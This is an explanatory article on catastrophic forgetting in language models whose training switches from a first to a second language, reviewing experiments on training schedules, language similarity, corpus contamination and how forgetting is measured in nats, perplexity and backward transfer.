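# Catastrophic forgetting when a language model's training switches to a second language

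## How a language model is trained, and what a change of language changes

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of earlier learning that begins when a neural network trains on something new. When a language model's training switches from one language to another, its predictions in the first language get much worse. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in far smaller networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Developers encounter it when they build a model for a language with little text, because they often take a model trained mostly on English and continue its training in the new language. Psycholinguists encounter it when they train small bilingual models from scratch to compare them with people, who are much less prone to it. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel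 and colleagues, 2025) points out that adults who emigrate do not typically forget their first language entirely.

L1 will mean the first language a model trains on, and L2 the second. Either can be English.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks, and sometimes single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which researchers choose before training starts. They often build this list with byte-pair encoding. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Tokenization* (2026) describe the procedure, which starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats the counting and merging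 until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, and rare words are split into several. The average number of tokens per word also varies by language. In the training text that Constantinescu and colleagues prepared, about 600 million tokens amounted to 408 million words of English but only 311 million words of Finnish.

Experiments with two languages usually use a single vocabulary that covers both from the start. Switching languages therefore changes which tokens appear in the training text, but not the vocabulary itself.

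To get from text to probabilities, the model first turns the preceding tokens into a list of numbers, *h*. In the models of Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, *h* has 768 entries. For each token *t* in the vocabulary the model also stores a list of the same length, *w_t*, the token's output weights. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score, *z_t*. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

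p_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z_s) over every token s in the vocabulary)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities must add up to one, one token's probability can rise only if another's falls. The same constraint applies to a real vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of tokens (32,000 in the models of Constantinescu and colleagues, about 50,000 in those of Arnett and colleagues) and includes the tokens of both languages.

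### Loss, and what a nat is worth

Training needs a measure of how wrong the model's probabilities are. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) call the method self-supervised because the text itself supplies the right answer, which is the token that comes next. The loss at one position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the toy example, the loss is 0.4 if the first token was correct and 2.4 if the third was. The average over many positions is the cross-entropy loss, which psycholinguists call mean surprisal. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

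At a loss of 3 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 20, and at 4 nats about 1 in 55. Each additional nat divides the probability by roughly 2.7, so a rise that looks small on a chart can be a large change in the predictions. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

The typical probability a model gives the correct token is a geometric mean, so very bad predictions lower it sharply. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at half the positions and 0.001 at the other half. Its average loss is about 3.5 nats, even though it predicts half the tokens correctly with high confidence.

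Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 nats gives a perplexity of about 20, which is the same uncertainty as choosing at random among 20 equally likely tokens.

Researchers measure loss on text held out of training, because a model can score well on text it has memorised. Arnett and colleagues set aside a million tokens per language. Constantinescu and colleagues trained on 83 per cent of their text and divided the rest equally between validation and final testing. Measuring loss does not change the model, so researchers can keep measuring L1 loss throughout L2 training, which is how they observe the forgetting.

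### Weights, gradient descent and checkpoints

Everything a model has learned sits in its weights, the adjustable numbers in its calculations. The models of Arnett and colleagues use GPT-2, an older and by now very small design, with 124 million weights. The weights start out random. Training then repeats one step many thousands of times:

1. Take a batch of text and compute the model's loss on it.
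2. Work out, for every weight, how the loss on that batch would change if the weight moved slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient.
3. Move every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

Gradient descent updates the weights by the rule new weights = old weights − η × gradient, where η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Widely used versions such as Adam also rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients.

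The gradient with respect to a token's score is p_t − 1 for the correct token and p_t for every other token (Han, Song and Park, 2026, *A Deafening Silence*). If the third token in the toy example was the correct one, the gradient pushes its score up with a strength of 0.91 and pushes the other two down with strengths of 0.67 and 0.24. Each position in the training text therefore pushes the score of one token up slightly and the scores of all other tokens in the vocabulary down.

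Arnett and colleagues train for 128,000 steps, with a batch of 128 sequences of 128 tokens, or 16,384 tokens, at each step. They save 47 checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at a given step: one every 10,000 steps during L1 training, one every 10 steps for the first 200 steps after L2 is introduced, and then less and less often. Researchers can load the checkpoint from step 64,010 to test the model just after the change of language. Salhan, Arnett and colleagues (2026) likewise restart a dense series of checkpoints in *Beetle*, a collection of 285 bilingual models, each time the language mixture enters a new phase.

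Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook free online, treat tokens and large language models at chapter length.

### A new language as a shift in the training distribution

Each batch is a sample from a larger body of text. The relative frequencies of tokens, phrases and sentence structures in that text make up the training distribution. Gradient descent lowers the loss on samples from this distribution, and loss on any other text falls only as a by-product. Researchers call a change in the source of the batches a distribution shift. Moving from newspapers to legal prose is a mild shift, since the common words and nearly all of the grammar stay the same.

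Much less carries over when the language changes. Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning Under Language Shift*, treat a change of language as a limiting case of distribution shift. To measure one part of that shift, they counted how often each token occurs in a sample of each language and compared the counts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two languages use the same tokens in the same proportions and 0 when they share no tokens. The similarity is 0.92 for Danish and Norwegian, 0.58 for English and Danish, and 0.35 for English and Icelandic.

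Han and colleagues take test passages of the kind a model trained on earlier and measure the share of positions where the correct token is rare in the new training text, meaning that it is the correct answer in that text fewer than 1,000 times. They call this share the vocabulary deficiency. For Pythia, a family of openly documented models, it is 34 per cent when the new text is mathematics, 56 per cent when it is computer code and 63 per cent when it is Korean. For the Chinese model Qwen2.5, the three figures are closer together, at 51, 53 and 61 per cent.

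A difference in script can widen the gap between two languages. Arnett and colleagues note that English and Greek have essentially no tokens in common, whereas English can share some with Dutch, Spanish or Polish.

Grammar changes too. In English, only word order shows who did the biting in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Polish and Greek mark this with word endings and have freer word order, so a model that has learned from English to rely on position has to learn a different cue. Some pairs of languages differ much more than others. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026) reports that, of the 103 syntactic features in a standard database, German differs from English on 8 and Finnish on 22.

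Finally, if training moves to L2 alone, the batches contain no L1 text, so bad predictions in L1 no longer add to the loss that gradient descent is lowering. In practice, a little L1 text remains. Gogoulou and colleagues ran a language detector over their training data, and it classed about 3 per cent of the Norwegian examples as English, 1.3 per cent of the Danish and 0.5 per cent of the Icelandic.

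### Three schedules

Whether L1 text disappears depends on the training schedule, and most of the experiments use one of three.

In an **abrupt switch**, the model trains on L1 alone and then on L2 alone. Arnett and colleagues switch at step 64,000 of 128,000. Constantinescu and colleagues make six passes through 600 million tokens of L1, then do the same with L2. Their learning-rate schedules also differ, which could affect how far the weights move. Constantinescu and colleagues restart the learning rate when L2 begins, as is usual when adapting a finished model, while Arnett and colleagues list a single schedule for the whole run, in which the rate declines steadily after an initial warm-up.

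In a **mixed second stage**, the model again trains on L1 alone at first, then on batches that mix L1 and L2, usually in equal parts.

In a schedule that is **interleaved from the start**, L1 and L2 alternate throughout, and neither has a period to itself.

Unfortunately the papers name these differently, and they use the same words for different things.

| Schedule | Arnett and colleagues | Constantinescu and colleagues | Salhan and colleagues |
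|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | sequential | sequential | none |
| Mixed second stage | simultaneous | sequential-interleaved | simultaneous |
| Interleaved from the start | none | interleaved | balanced |

Salhan and colleagues also have a "sequential" schedule, in which L2 is introduced gradually until it makes up two thirds of the mixture and L1 one third. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) use "simultaneous" for interleaving from the start. In *Language Exposure Matters*, which covers three languages, Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) call interleaving from the start "mixed" and one language followed by a balanced mixture "curriculum". In their conclusion, they also describe the mixed schedule as simultaneous and the curriculum schedule as sequential.

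Much of the confusion over the terms "simultaneous" and "sequential" comes from research on human bilinguals. Hwang and colleagues note that simultaneous learners meet both languages from an early age, while sequential learners add the second later. The terms describe when the second language (L2) begins. For forgetting, it matters more whether training on the first language (L1) continues, which neither term specifies. For example, *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading* (2026) lists the work of Arnett and colleagues among studies that introduce L2 "sequentially", although L1 training stops in only half of the models in that work.

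Interleaving from the start and mixed second stages differ in when L2 is added to ongoing L1 training. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) adds L2 at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of a 64,000-step run and continues L1 throughout. Adding L2 at step 0 is interleaving from the start, and the three later settings are mixed second stages. An abrupt switch is different because L1 training ends. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) also stops training on one language, but it begins with a model trained on both English and French.

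The schedules can also differ in how much of each language they contain, which makes them harder to compare. In the experiments of Arnett and colleagues, L1 makes up half of all the training text under an abrupt switch and three quarters under a mixed second stage, so a model that keeps its L1 better under the mixed schedule has also trained on more L1 text. Constantinescu and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare an abrupt switch with interleaving from the start, because both schedules contain the same amount of each language in a different order.

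A network of this size has room for at least some pairs of languages, so it need not lose one of them under every training schedule. Zeng and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 50 million words of English interleaved with 50 million words of Spanish, Chinese or Dutch. It did about as well in English as a model trained on 50 million words of English alone, and it also learned the other language. Their text was simple, mostly artificial dialogue between a parent and a child. Arnett and colleagues, who trained models of the same size on web text, suspect that theirs may reach the limits of their capacity when the two languages are very different. But for at least some pairs, gradient descent finds weights that serve both languages when both are in the batches. For those pairs, lack of capacity doesn't explain why a model loses its first language when it is then trained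 on the second alone.

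## What experiments show when training switches to a second language

Arnett and colleagues trained sixteen GPT-2 models from scratch to study whether bilingual models share grammar between their languages, and half of the models forgot one of their two languages. Each model paired English with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. They trained every pair in both orders, and each order once with an abrupt switch to the second language and once with a second stage that mixed the two. Each stage used about a billion tokens.

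### Loss and grammar after the switch

When the second stage of training mixes L1 and L2 text, L1 loss keeps falling, though more slowly than in the first half of the run. L2 loss is high until L2 text enters the batches, then drops immediately. When training instead switches abruptly to L2, L1 loss rises sharply and stays high for the remaining 64,000 steps. The pattern is similar in all the language pairs.

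How much L1 loss rises depends on the language pair. With English as L1, the rise is smallest when L2 is Dutch, larger for Spanish and Polish, and largest for Greek. Arnett and colleagues publish the losses only as curves, and they trained only one model for each combination, so a small gap between two curves could be due to chance. But the order roughly matches how closely the languages resemble English, and they tentatively attribute the differences to this similarity.

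After training on a billion tokens of Spanish, a model's loss on English may rise because it gives English words less probability in general, even if it has kept its English grammar. BLiMP partly checks for this with pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A general shift of probability towards Spanish tokens would lower the probability of both sentences by about the same amount, so it wouldn't change the result.

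English BLiMP scores fall rapidly after an abrupt switch and level off at around step 80,000. By the end of the run, every abrupt-switch model with English as L1 scores lower than it did at step 10,000, when it had trained on only about 160 million tokens of English. The models have therefore lost some English grammar as well as the tendency to predict English. In some of them, though, an English sentence still primes the same construction in L2. When the second stage mixes both languages, the scores dip slightly when L2 is introduced and then recover.

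### More training on the first language does not protect it

Some psychologists who work with neural networks have argued that a language becomes harder to dislodge the longer a model trains on it, an effect they call entrenchment. Constantinescu and colleagues summarise the reasoning. In a network with random weights, the units give intermediate outputs, and each correction changes the weights a lot. As training continues, the outputs move towards their extremes, where even a large error changes the weights very little. If all successful learning works this way, a well-trained model should keep its first language and struggle to learn a second.

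To test the first of these predictions, they trained models on English and then switched to German, which is closely related to English, or Finnish, which is unrelated. They did this with GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and a RoBERTa model of about the same size, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides.

They report perplexity per character instead of per token so that languages with different tokenization can be compared. This makes the numbers look small. In one of their experiments, English perplexity ranges from about 2.3 to 2.5. If a token averages four characters, a perplexity of 2.4 per character corresponds to a loss of about 3.5 nats per token, and a rise from 2.4 to 2.7 adds nearly half a nat per token.

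After the abrupt switch, English perplexity climbs quickly in both designs. Constantinescu and colleagues judge from the final values that the models have forgotten almost everything they had learned of English, and write that L2 seems to have replaced it completely. When the second stage mixes the two languages, the models don't lose their English, and RoBERTa keeps improving in it. An abrupt switch harms only L1. When the researchers reversed the order, with English second, the abrupt-switch models ended up slightly better at English than models that had interleaved the two languages from the start, though worse than models trained on English alone.

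Their third measure, after perplexity and BLiMP, is a set of tasks from GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is favourable. Scores on these tasks drop less after the switch than scores on BLiMP. But before scoring a model on a task, the researchers train all of its weights on English examples of that task, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the drop is smaller because some English survived the switch or because the model relearned enough of it during this extra training.

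To test entrenchment more severely, they extended training from six passes per language to 48. L1 was now German or Finnish, and the abrupt switch to English still caused a substantial loss in it. Long training therefore doesn't make L1 safe. It might still help a little, but the experiment can't settle this, because they ran each schedule only once and the perplexities of German and Finnish are not directly comparable with those of English in the shorter experiment. Repeating the same text eight times as often also differs from training on eight times as much text. The team suggests that earlier researchers found entrenchment because their networks were tiny, whereas a model with over a hundred million weights may have enough spare capacity to learn its first language fully and still change.

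They also note that restarting the learning rate when L2 begins, as their method does, produces larger steps, which could make the models artificially easy to change. The results from Arnett and colleagues partly address this concern, because their learning rate keeps declining linearly through the switch. If it reaches zero at the last step, as such schedules usually do, it has fallen to a little over half its peak when L2 begins. L1 loss still rises sharply. A much lower rate might slow the forgetting, but neither group tried one.

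Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, varied the length of first-language training more finely, using recordings instead of text. They trained HuBERT, a model that learns from raw audio, on English speech addressed to small children. They saved it at ten points between 5,000 and 120,000 steps and trained each copy for another 120,000 steps on Japanese or French. Then they tested whether the model could still tell English sounds apart. In the test, the model is given three short syllables, such as "dig", "dog" and another "dig" from a different speaker, and has to match the third to one of the first two.

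The copies with the most English training tended to lose the most accuracy, and those with the least got better at English after training on another language. When the second stage still included English, the copies that switched late did not lose accuracy. Switching to French reduced accuracy less than switching to Japanese.

The measure exaggerates this pattern, which looks like the opposite of entrenchment. Koga and colleagues subtract each copy's accuracy before L2 training from its accuracy afterwards. A copy with very little English training has little accuracy to lose and can gain from anything it learns about speech in general, while a copy near its best has more to lose and almost no room to improve. Their results support the weaker conclusion that longer L1 training gave no protection, which agrees with the findings on text.

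### Adults, adopted children and models

People who emigrate as adults rarely lose their first language, but children who stop hearing theirs can. Constantinescu and colleagues describe research in which Korean-born adults adopted by French families as children showed no recognition of Korean, even though some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

Most adult emigrants keep using their first language in phone calls, in reading, or in talking to themselves, so their situation is closer to a second stage that mixes both languages than to an abrupt switch. A better comparison for an abrupt switch is an adopted child who never hears the first language again. The models resemble the adopted child however long they have trained on L1, and show no sign of reaching the point at which a person's first language becomes hard to lose.

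*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts faster than people who had never known the language. The advantage did not extend to grammar. The adoptees in Sweden were worse at judging whether Korean sentences were grammatical than Swedish speakers who had not been adopted.

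They then simulated adoption with speech recognition models, which turn recordings into text. They trained each model on English, French or German for up to 8,400 updates, then switched it to another of the three, holding the learning rate constant after warm-up. A model switched from German to French lost its German within about 4,000 updates. To measure the loss, they took the part of the model that processes sound, as altered by French training, and connected it to the original German part that writes the text. This combination predicted the next German token correctly 25.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25.4 per cent when the audio was scrambled, so the recording contributed almost nothing. Because restoring the original German output stage did not bring German back, the damage in this model must have reached the processing of sound itself. In French, the model ended up within 0.1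 percentage points of one trained only on French.

Plantinga et al. also found that such models relearn the lost language somewhat faster than models that never had it, and they argue that ordinary learning could explain part of what happens to adoptees. Constantinescu et al. and Koga et al. conclude that people probably need some innate mechanism, such as a change in the maturing brain, to explain the effects of age. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns the traces that remain after a language is lost and the second concerns why adults don't lose it in the first place.

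### A second language that improves the first

Gogoulou and colleagues found cases where an abrupt switch helps L1, whereas it always hurts L1 in the text models described so far. They trained every model on English first, then on one, two or three of Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, one after another and in every possible order, which gives fifteen sequences. Each new language replaces the one before it and lasts for 35,000 steps, or about 73 billion tokens, some seventy times as much text as a stage in the experiment of Arnett and colleagues. They ran every sequence at three model sizes.

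The table gives the loss on English test text, in nats, for models with different training histories.

| Training history | 126 million weights | 356 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 3.45 | 3.08 | 2.79 |
| English, then Danish | 3.17 | 2.84 | 2.57 |
| Danish only | 3.34 | 3.15 | 2.92 |
| English, then Norwegian | 3.41 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Norwegian only | 3.50 | 3.20 | 2.95 |
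| English, then Icelandic | 4.43 | 4.01 | 3.89 |
| Icelandic only | 4.60 | 4.34 | 4.15 |

Training on Icelandic raises the smallest model's English loss by 0.98 nats, which takes its perplexity from about 32 to 84. Training on Danish lowers the loss by 0.28 nats, and Norwegian lowers it very slightly. The larger models are better at English throughout, but Icelandic raises their loss by similar amounts, 0.93 nats at the middle size and 1.10 at the largest.

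A small model trained on English and then on Icelandic has an English loss of 4.43, compared with 4.60 for a model trained on Icelandic alone. The 73 billion tokens of English therefore lower the final English loss by only 0.17 nats. The difference is about the same for Danish, smaller for Norwegian, and somewhat larger in the bigger models, at between 0.18 and 0.35 nats. So English loss after the switch depends mostly on how much English a model can learn from the second corpus alone, and only a little on its earlier training.

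The longer sequences give similar results. In the smallest models, English loss ends between 3.16 and 3.20 in all five sequences that finish with Danish, between 3.35 and 3.42 in the five that finish with Norwegian, and between 4.31 and 4.43 in the five that finish with Icelandic. The languages between English and the last one make almost no difference. When a model trains on Icelandic and then on Danish, its English loss falls from 4.43 after Icelandic to 3.20 after Danish.

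At the smallest size, a model trained only on Danish predicts English better than a model trained only on English, which is hard to believe. Either the Danish corpus contains much more English than it appears to, or the English-only model is a weak baseline. Gogoulou and colleagues favour the first explanation. They also use it to explain why a small model trained jointly on all the languages reaches 2.75 on English, far below the English-only model's 3.45. If the baseline is weak, some of the improvement after Danish comes from its poor starting point. That would not affect the damage done by Icelandic, which is much larger.

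### Similar grammar, or stray English?

Gogoulou and colleagues compare several possible reasons why some languages cause more forgetting than others. These include how similar the two corpora's token counts are, how similar the languages' grammar is according to a database of linguistic features, and contamination, meaning text in one language that ends up in another's corpus. Their data contain nine cases in which a model trained on one language and then immediately on a second. For each case, the table below lists these measures and the change in loss on the earlier language, calculated from their figures for the smallest models. A positive change means forgetting.

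| Earlier language | Later language | Change in loss on the earlier language | Token similarity | Grammatical similarity | Earlier language's share of the later corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Danish | −0.28 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.32% |
| English | Norwegian | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 3.16% |
| Norwegian | Danish | +0.62 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.98% |
| Danish | Norwegian | +0.80 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.12% |
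| English | Icelandic | +0.98 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.48% |
| Norwegian | Icelandic | +2.27 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.11% |
| Danish | Icelandic | +2.30 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.07% |
| Icelandic | Norwegian | +2.38 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.001% |
| Icelandic | Danish | +2.75 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.0003% |

Token similarity predicts forgetting poorly. Danish and Norwegian use nearly the same tokens in nearly the same proportions, yet training on either one reduces performance on the other, while neither reduces performance on English. English and Icelandic have the least similar token counts of any pair, but training on Icelandic harms performance on English much less than on Danish and Norwegian. The database's features for the sounds of each language don't help predict forgetting of English either, because they give English the same score with all three other languages.

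Grammatical similarity is a better predictor, since it ranks Danish closest to English, then Norwegian, then Icelandic, which matches the order of the damage to English. But the score of 0.33 for Danish and Norwegian is odd, because their grammars are much closer to each other than either is to English. The database has gaps, which *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* fills with features from related and neighbouring languages, and scores based on incomplete entries may not mean much. Similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot explain why Danish damages Icelandic more than Icelandic damages Danish.

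Across the nine cases, the model forgets less when the later corpus is more contaminated with the earlier language, except in two pairs of neighbours in the table. In one pair, the model forgets less English after training on Danish than on Norwegian, although the Norwegian corpus contains more than twice as much English. Gogoulou and colleagues attribute this to grammatical similarity and conclude that a combination of the two factors fits best. With so few languages, it's hard to say how much grammar adds. The difference it has to explain is about a quarter of a nat, while the differences that go with contamination are up to ten times as large.

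A language detector classed 1.32 per cent of the Danish corpus as English. If examples in different languages are about equally long, that is nearly a billion tokens, about as much as the whole L1 stage in the experiment of Arnett and colleagues. On the same assumption, the Norwegian corpus contains over two billion tokens of English and the Icelandic one about 350 million, while the Danish corpus contains only about 200,000 tokens of Icelandic. The switch from English to Danish therefore removes most English from training but not all of it, and English loss falls for much the same reason as in a mixed second stage.

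The real amounts may be higher, because the detector gives each example a single label and would count a Danish web page with a few English sentences as Danish. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* shows how common mixed text can be. To collect 64 million clean sentences for each language, it checked the language of individual words as well as whole sentences, and it removed about 48 million mixed-language sentences from Indonesian alone. However, it kept L1 in training throughout, so its results cannot show what happens when training switches abruptly to text that clean.

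The Dutch result has the same problem. Arnett and colleagues noticed that English loss drops quickly in their Dutch models before those models are meant to receive any English, and they suspect that the Dutch corpus contains some. If it does, their English-to-Dutch model kept receiving a little English after the switch, which would make English loss rise less. Dutch is also the closest of the four languages to English, which could have the same effect, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Still, contamination is very unlikely to have been on the same scale as in the Danish models, because one per cent of a billion-token stage is only about ten million tokens. This may be why switching to Dutch still hurt English while switching to Danish improved it.

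### Does the script matter?

In Arnett and colleagues' experiment, switching to Greek damaged English the most. Greek was the only one of the four languages with a different script, so the switch to it should leave English with the highest vocabulary deficiency. But Greek also differs from English in grammar, so we can't tell from this one pair which difference matters.

In *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) compared 52 languages on a different kind of task. They taught XLM-R, a model already trained on many languages, to label the parts of spoken-style commands, such as the time in a request to set an alarm. They trained it on 11,500 commands per language, one language at a time, and repeated the process with the languages in five different orders. The model scored 66 out of 100 on average, against 75 for a model trained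 on all the languages together. When they froze the original weights and trained one small add-on module shared by all the languages, the score fell to about 60. Using a separate module for each language kept it at 72 or 73.

Chinese and Japanese did the most harm to what the model had already learned, and Khelli and colleagues conclude that languages in non-Latin scripts are more prone to forgetting. Greek doesn't fit this pattern, because it was among the languages that did the least harm, along with Norwegian, Catalan and Portuguese. Greek may be less disruptive to a model that already knows some Greek than to one that has trained only on English.

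The measure also has a problem. Their score for each language compares the average performance on all languages learned so far, before and after that language is added to the sequence, so it measures the harm a language does to others better than the harm others do to it. If the average includes the new language, as it seems to under their definition, a language in which the task is hard will lower the score even if the model forgets nothing.

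Their language-by-language results for one of the five orders avoid that problem and show that the damage depends on the pair of languages. When training reached Chinese, the eighteenth language in that order, scores fell in many of the other languages but rose in Japanese, which borrows many of its characters from Chinese.

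## How forgetting is measured in language models

Experiments so far report forgetting in nats per token, in perplexity per character, and as the percentage of sentence pairs a model gets right. These units do not convert into one another, and the same model can look badly damaged by one measure and only slightly damaged by another. The result also depends on the comparison model, the test text, and when the model is tested.

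### The rise in loss

The most direct measure is the difference between two losses on the same held-out L1 text, one from the moment of the switch and one from the end of L2 training:

forgetting = L_after − L_before

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a rise of 0.1 nats in loss increases perplexity by about 11 per cent, and a rise of 0.7 nats roughly doubles it. Measuring the rise in loss requires only two checkpoints and some ordinary text, so nearly every study reports it.

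Developers who adapt a finished model usually have several older kinds of text to worry about. Han and colleagues, who adapt models to Korean, mathematics or computer code, therefore average the rise over a set of old domains:

forgetting = average over the old domains *d* of [L_after(d) − L_before(d)]

In their main experiments with Korean, the old domains are English text and code, which count equally in the average regardless of how much of each the model originally trained on. Replacing the code with other text could change the average without any change in the model, so they compare results only within one fixed set of test texts. They also report learning, the fall in loss on the new text, since a model may have forgotten little only because it learned nothing new. When they test a remedy, they report the reduction, the share of forgetting it removes. If forgetting falls from 0.60 nats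 to 0.24, the reduction is 60 per cent.

### Backward transfer

Continual learning is the study of networks that train on one task after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced a formula that later papers in the field still use in one form or another. They finish training on a task, test the network on all *T* tasks, and repeat this after every task. R(i, j) is the accuracy on task *j* after training on task *i*. Backward transfer is then

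BWT = [(R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + (R(T,2) − R(2,2)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1))] / (T − 1)

Each term in backward transfer is the accuracy on one task at the end of the whole sequence minus the accuracy just after the network learned that task, so a negative value means forgetting. Lower loss is better, so the subtraction is reversed when loss replaces accuracy. With two languages there is only one term, L_before − L_after, which is the negative of the rise in first-language loss.

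This table gives the test losses for Gogoulou and colleagues' smallest model as it trains on English, then Danish, then Icelandic.

| After training on | English loss | Danish loss | Icelandic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.45 | 4.85 | 6.38 |
| then Danish | 3.17 | 2.54 | not reported |
| then Icelandic | 4.32 | 4.84 | 2.52 |

English loss ends 0.87 nats above its level just after English training, and Danish loss ends 2.30 nats above its level just after Danish training, so average forgetting is about 1.6 nats. But the model predicted English better after Danish training than it had before, so English loss ends 1.15 nats above its lowest point, and measuring from the lowest point raises the average to about 1.7. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) defines "average forgetting" in this second way. Other papers use the same name for the first,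 so readers have to check which formula was used. With two languages and one test at the end of each, both formulas give the same number.

Averaging forgetting over languages can also mislead. When a model is trained on English, then Icelandic, then Danish, its loss on English ends 0.25 nats lower than it started, and its loss on Icelandic ends 2.75 nats higher. The average is 1.25 nats of forgetting, which hides the improvement in English and understates the forgetting in Icelandic.

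### How much of the first language is gone

A rise of 0.98 nats, which is what Icelandic does to the English of the smallest model, multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. It doesn't tell us whether the model has lost a tenth of its English or nearly all of it. For that we need the English loss of a model that trained on the same Icelandic text and never had an English stage:

share lost = (L_after − L_before) / (L_never − L_before)

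Forgetting can be measured by dividing the rise in a model's English loss after the switch by the amount English training had lowered that loss, compared with a model trained only on Icelandic. The small model's English loss was 3.45 before the switch and 4.43 after it, and the Icelandic-only model's was 4.60. The small model therefore forgot 0.98 of the 1.15 nats it had gained from English training, or 85 per cent. For the largest model, the losses were 2.79, 3.89 and 4.15, so it forgot 1.10 of 1.36 nats, or 81 per cent. The middle-sized model forgot 74 per cent. Gogoulou and colleagues publish the losses but not these shares, which are calculated from their figures.

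The largest model forgot more English than the smallest when measured by the raw rise in loss, but slightly less when measured by the share. No repeat runs were reported, so neither difference is strong evidence, but whether bigger models appear to forget less depends on the measure used.

It depends on the reference point too. The next table compares the small model's final English loss of 4.43 with four possible references.

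| Reference | English loss | Final loss minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before the switch | 3.45 | +0.98 |
| A model trained only on Icelandic | 4.60 | −0.17 |
| A model trained jointly on all four languages | 2.75 | +1.68 |
| Equal probability for all 64,000 tokens | 11.07 | −6.64 |

If the formula used equal guessing among all tokens as its reference instead of the Icelandic-only model, the measured gain from the English stage would be 7.62 nats and the share lost would fall from 85 per cent to 13, even though the model had forgotten just as much. A model gains most of those 7.62 nats by training on almost any text, for instance by learning that some tokens are very common and most are rare, and training on Icelandic doesn't undo that. The Icelandic-only model is the better reference because it isolates what only the English stage could have taught, though not perfectly,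 since the Icelandic corpus contains a little English.

The formula breaks down with more contamination. At the smallest size, the Danish-only model's English loss is 0.11 nats below that of the English-only model, so the English stage appears to have had a negative value. The formula then gives about 250 per cent forgetting for a model whose English improved after Danish training.

The jointly trained model shows how good the English could have been under another schedule. Gogoulou and colleagues trained it for 105,000 steps on four languages, but trained the model that switched for only 70,000 steps on two, so the gap of 1.68 nats reflects more than forgetting. The interleaved models of Constantinescu and colleagues give a cleaner comparison because the amounts of text match. The same team also trained a model that stayed with L1 throughout, moving to a second L1 corpus of the same size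 when the other models began L2. Its English kept improving, though more slowly. Comparing a switched model with this one therefore measures both the knowledge it lost and the improvement it missed.

An experiment that trains models on each language pair in both orders doesn't need a separate reference model to measure forgetting. Arnett and colleagues, for example, trained one model on Dutch and then English, and another on English and then Dutch. At step 64,000 the first model had seen only Dutch, so its results on English tests are the reference for how much English the second model retains.

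### Tokens, characters and borrowed test text

That comparison would be exact only if both models split text the same way. Arnett and colleagues trained a separate tokenizer for each model, on text with the same language proportions as the model's training data. The tokenizer for an abrupt-switch model of English and Greek is trained on equal parts of each, while the tokenizer for a model with a mixed second stage is trained on three parts L1 to one part L2. The same English passage can therefore become a different number of tokens in each model.

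Suppose two models each have a total loss of 800 nats on a 1,000-character passage. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their losses are 3.2 and 4.0 nats per token, though they predict the passage equally well. If L2 training then adds 200 nats to each total, the loss rises by 0.8 nats per token for the first model and 1.0 for the second. Differences in tokenization could explain part of the gap Arnett and colleagues found between Dutch and Greek, although their results don't show how much.

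Dividing by characters removes the problem:

perplexity per character = exp(total loss in nats / number of characters)

Both models in the example go from 2.2 to 2.7. Constantinescu and colleagues report this measure, but it doesn't allow comparisons between languages. A Finnish character may not carry as much information as an English one, and the test texts differ, so a score of 2.5 in both languages doesn't show equal skill. Gogoulou and colleagues avoid the first difficulty by using the same tokenizer for every model, so their English losses can be compared directly.

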